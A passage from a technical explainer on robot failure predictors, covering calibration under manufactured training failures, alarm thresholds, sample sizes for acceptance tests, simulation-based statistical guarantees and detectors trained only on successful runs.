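Correcting the score for the failure rate in operation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the original score was accurate for the training mixture, so that about 90% of frames with a score of 0.9 were failures. The second is that failures and successes each look the same in training as in operation, and only their proportions change. Training on manufactured failures can easily violate the second assumption.

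Suppose 60% of the failures in the training set have motion blur, compared with 20% of the successes. A predictor that looks only at blur learns that blur triples the odds of failure and that a sharp image halves them. In the warehouse, real blur is harmless, and 10% of both failures and successes are blurred. The true risk is then 0.001 for blurred and sharp frames alike. The corrected score is about 0.003 for blurred frames, three times too high. For sharp frames, including those of the grey trolley in front of the grey wall, it is about 0.0005, half the true risk.

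No formula can fix this, because the predictor has learned the wrong relationship. To detect it, the developer can group real frames by corrected score and count the failures in each group. Of 10,000 frames with a corrected score near 0.009, about 90 should be failures.

### Setting the alarm threshold

If one frame in 1,000 is a failure, most alarms from a predictor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate are false. In a million frames, about 28 hours of driving, the predictor catches 900 of the 1,000 failures. It also raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

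| False alarm rate | False alarms per million frames | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

Better recall would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the predictor caught all 1,000 failures, that share would be only 9% at a false alarm rate of 1%. To raise it further, the developer has to reduce false alarms.

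Smoothing the score over time keeps a single odd frame from stopping the cart. Kuhn averaged the predictions over the same length of time as the input. For the network that used three seconds of vehicle state, this raised accuracy from 75.9% to 78.2% in an early test. The gain is small because neighbouring frames tend to be wrong together. Smoothing also delays the alarm, and the cart travels 6 metres in three seconds, so its score could be averaged over only a few frames.

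The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much worse a missed obstacle is than a needless stop. If a miss is 100 times as bad, and stopping always prevents the harm, the cart should stop whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1/101, or about 0.0099. The frame with the corrected score of 0.009 is just below that threshold. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.001 and the cart should stop for that frame, although more than 99% of stops at that score would be needless.

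These limits are reliable only if the corrected scores are, so the developer should also set the threshold directly on real failures. For each of the 30 failures in the threshold set, they take the highest score the predictor gave while the cart still had time to brake. A threshold just below the lowest of these 30 scores catches them all. If the failures are independent and typical, the developer can be about 96% confident that recall on new failures is at least 90%, because a threshold with lower recall would have at most a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of catching all 30.

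If the alarm has to catch every recorded failure, one unusual failure can force a much lower threshold. If 29 failures score above 0.6 and the one involving the grey trolley scores 0.05, catching that one may mean stopping the robot on a large share of ordinary frames. The developer then has to decide whether to tolerate the stops, retrain the predictor, or leave that failure to another safeguard, such as a bumper switch.

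### How many real failures an acceptance test needs

The final test uses the same arithmetic. If the predictor's true recall is r, it catches n independent failures without a miss with probability rⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, the developer needs 0.9ⁿ to be below 0.05, which takes at least 29 failures, all caught. The table gives the number of real failures needed for each number of misses.

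| Recall to show, with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The developer's 60 test failures are enough to show 95% recall if the predictor catches them all, or 90% if it misses one. If it misses two, showing even 90% would take 61 failures. Showing 99% recall would take 299 failures without a miss, or about 1,660 hours of driving at the assumed failure rate.

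A small test also rejects many good predictors. One with a true recall of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching 29 failures in a row, and one with 99% recall still fails the test a quarter of the time. The developer should therefore collect more failures than the minimum and set the permitted number of misses in advance. Excluding a miss afterwards invalidates the result. So does retraining after a failed test and retesting on the same failures, because each attempt gives a poor predictor another chance to pass.

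These numbers are valid only if the failures are independent. Ten misses of the same trolley in the same corner on different days provide less evidence than ten independent misses. The result also applies only to failures like those in the test set. If 50 of the 60 failures involve glare, the test provides little evidence about how the predictor performs in dim aisles.

If the developer fills the gap with manufactured failures, the test can overstate recall on real ones. Suppose the developer has 10 real failures and adds 289 manufactured ones to reach 299. A predictor that catches every manufactured failure but only 90% of real ones has a 35% chance of passing without a miss, which would appear to show 99% recall with 95% confidence.

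Manufactured failures could count in the acceptance test only if the developer had shown that the predictor catches them as often as real ones, and for the same reasons. Showing this also takes many real failures, because even with 100 of them and a recall near 90%, the measured recall is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. A developer who has that many real failures can usually use them for the test instead.

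Testing the predictor on manufactured failures is still worthwhile before the final test. If it misses a plausible one, that is a reason to retrain it, and the miss was found without using up any real failures.

The false alarm rate needs its own test, but driving without vision failures is easy to record. If 299 independent stretches of normal driving produce no false alarms, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of such stretches produce one.

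### Guarantees that hold for simulated environments

Statistical theory can also give a guarantee from the training data, without a separate test set. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained failure predictors for a drone and a robot arm in this way. Their method treats one environment, such as a room with a particular arrangement of obstacles, as one example. It learns a probability distribution over networks and draws a network from it for use. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error in new environments is at most

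training error + √[(K + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

Here N is the number of training environments, and K measures how far training moved the distribution from a starting distribution. The developer has to choose that starting distribution without using the N environments. A predictor that changes a lot to fit its training data has a large K and a weaker guarantee.

With δ = 0.05, the formula gives a margin of 17 percentage points for 100 environments, 6 for 1,000 and 2 for 10,000, even if K is zero. Few developers can run a robot in 10,000 real rooms, so the team used simulation.

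When failures are rare, a bound on total errors has the same weakness as plain accuracy. In a simple example from Farid and colleagues, where 12.5% of the cases are failures, the predictor with the fewest total errors misses all of them. They therefore derived separate bounds for the share of failures missed and the share of successes wrongly flagged. A developer can also give misses more weight in training. The number of examples in the rarer class limits how tight these bounds can be, so the number of failures matters more than the total number of runs.

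For the drone, the team used 10,000 simulated environments to choose the starting distribution and another 10,000 to train the predictor and calculate the bound. For an arm that lifts mugs, they used 5,000 for each step. The arm used three control policies of different quality. The table compares the bound on total errors with the errors in new simulated environments and in real trials.

| Task | Bound | New simulated environments | Real trials misjudged |
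|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

In simulation, the bounds held and were fairly tight. In the real trials, the error rate for the middle policy was 13.3%, just above its bound. This could easily be chance, since 4 errors in 30 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%. But the bound doesn't cover the real trials, because it applies only to environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones, which came from the simulator. Farid and colleagues name differences between simulated and real camera images as a possible cause of the excess.

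The drone trials tested even less of the sim-to-real gap. The drone really flew, but a program generated its depth images from the positions of the drone and obstacles, which a motion capture system measured. The predictor caught all 11 real failures in these trials, which by the acceptance arithmetic shows a recall of at least 76%.

The team's method of checking the drone's alarms is worth copying. When the predictor stopped a flight, they repeated the flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. Without the second flight, they couldn't have told a false alarm from a prevented crash. With the cart, it is easier to let the predictor record its alarms without stopping the cart, while a person walks alongside with a stop button.

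If the cart's developer trained on 10,000 simulated warehouses, such a bound would be a useful check that the predictor hadn't merely memorised them. To extend the bound to real warehouses, the developer would have to show that the simulator produces the same mixture of scenes, images and failures as real warehouses do. Farid and colleagues also note that meaningful bounds are hard to get for a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time, because so few environments contain a failure. Their policies failed in 12% to 51% of the simulated environments.

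### Learning only from successful runs

A developer with hardly any real failures can train a detector on nominal data alone, as SelfOracle's developers did for driving. The FAIL-Detect method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* does this for robot arms in two stages.

In the first stage, a network learns to transform the robot's observations from successful runs so that they follow a known bell-shaped distribution. The risk score is an observation's distance from the centre of that distribution, which tends to be large when the observation is unlike those in the successful runs. This was the best of several scores its developers tried. Computing it took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier method that sampled 256 possible actions each time.

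In the second stage, a separate set of successful runs, the calibration runs, is used to set the threshold. The threshold changes over the course of a run because some moments, such as a grasp, naturally vary more than others. The method guarantees that a new successful run under the same conditions will stay below the threshold from start to finish with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. The probability is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs, as Farid and colleagues point out for this type of method, so the threshold from one particular set can produce false alarms more often than the chosen rate.

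FAIL-Detect was tested on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. With the best-performing failure score picked for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy a developer can expect, because a developer has to choose one score before seeing the results.

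Changed conditions caused more trouble on the real robot. The team crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or used a green towel for the spill after training the robot with white and grey ones. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, most methods did worse, and in some cases they flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Setting new thresholds on successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but the developer then needs such runs for every new setting. The team adds that these successful runs were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms on them may have been reasonable.

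*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that learns a humanoid robot's normal movements from large numbers of simulated runs. It then sets its thresholds using three one-minute runs on the real robot, so that constant differences between the simulated and the real robot don't trigger alarms. It raises an alarm if any single sensor reading or the full set of readings deviates far more than it did in those real runs. A simple check for values outside the normal range runs alongside the detector.

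On the real robot, RAPT caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal ones. None of the three other detectors in that comparison caught more than 18. The abnormal runs included pushes, collisions, extra loads, delays and motor failures. The researchers seem to have staged most of them, so the test is better evidence of transfer from simulation to a real robot than of recall on natural failures. With only 15 normal runs, the actual false alarm rate could be from about 1% to 30%.

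This method is attractive for the cart because simulated normal driving is easy to generate and a few minutes of real driving without incident are easy to record. But RAPT reads joint and body sensors, not camera images. A cart that hasn't seen a trolley moves just as it would on an empty floor, so its motion sensors would register nothing unusual until the collision.

Cameras don't fully solve this problem, because a detector trained only on normal examples is unlikely to flag an ordinary image of the grey trolley.

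*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) measured this blindness in STAC, a failure detector for robot arms. STAC checks whether the robot's planned actions stay consistent from one moment to the next, with a threshold set on successful runs. It worked well when the robot behaved erratically, but caught only 44% of failures in which the robot's actions were consistent but wrong. Adding a vision-language model that judged the robot's progress from video raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

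False alarms are also common. In a box-closing task with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the robot succeeded in 41% of the runs. Detectors that measured how much the images differed from those in successful runs flagged all of these successes as failures.

For the cart, a detector trained on nominal data is therefore most useful as a second alarm. It may react to a cracked lens or a new kind of floor that nobody thought to simulate, while the predictor trained on failures can learn that a low-contrast trolley is dangerous. Running both can push the false alarm rate as high as the sum of their separate rates, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

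A detector trained only on nominal data still needs real failures for its final test. Agia notes that a guarantee on detecting failures would require failed runs as well as successful ones. To show a recall of 90%, the developer needs the same 29 real failures, all of them detected.
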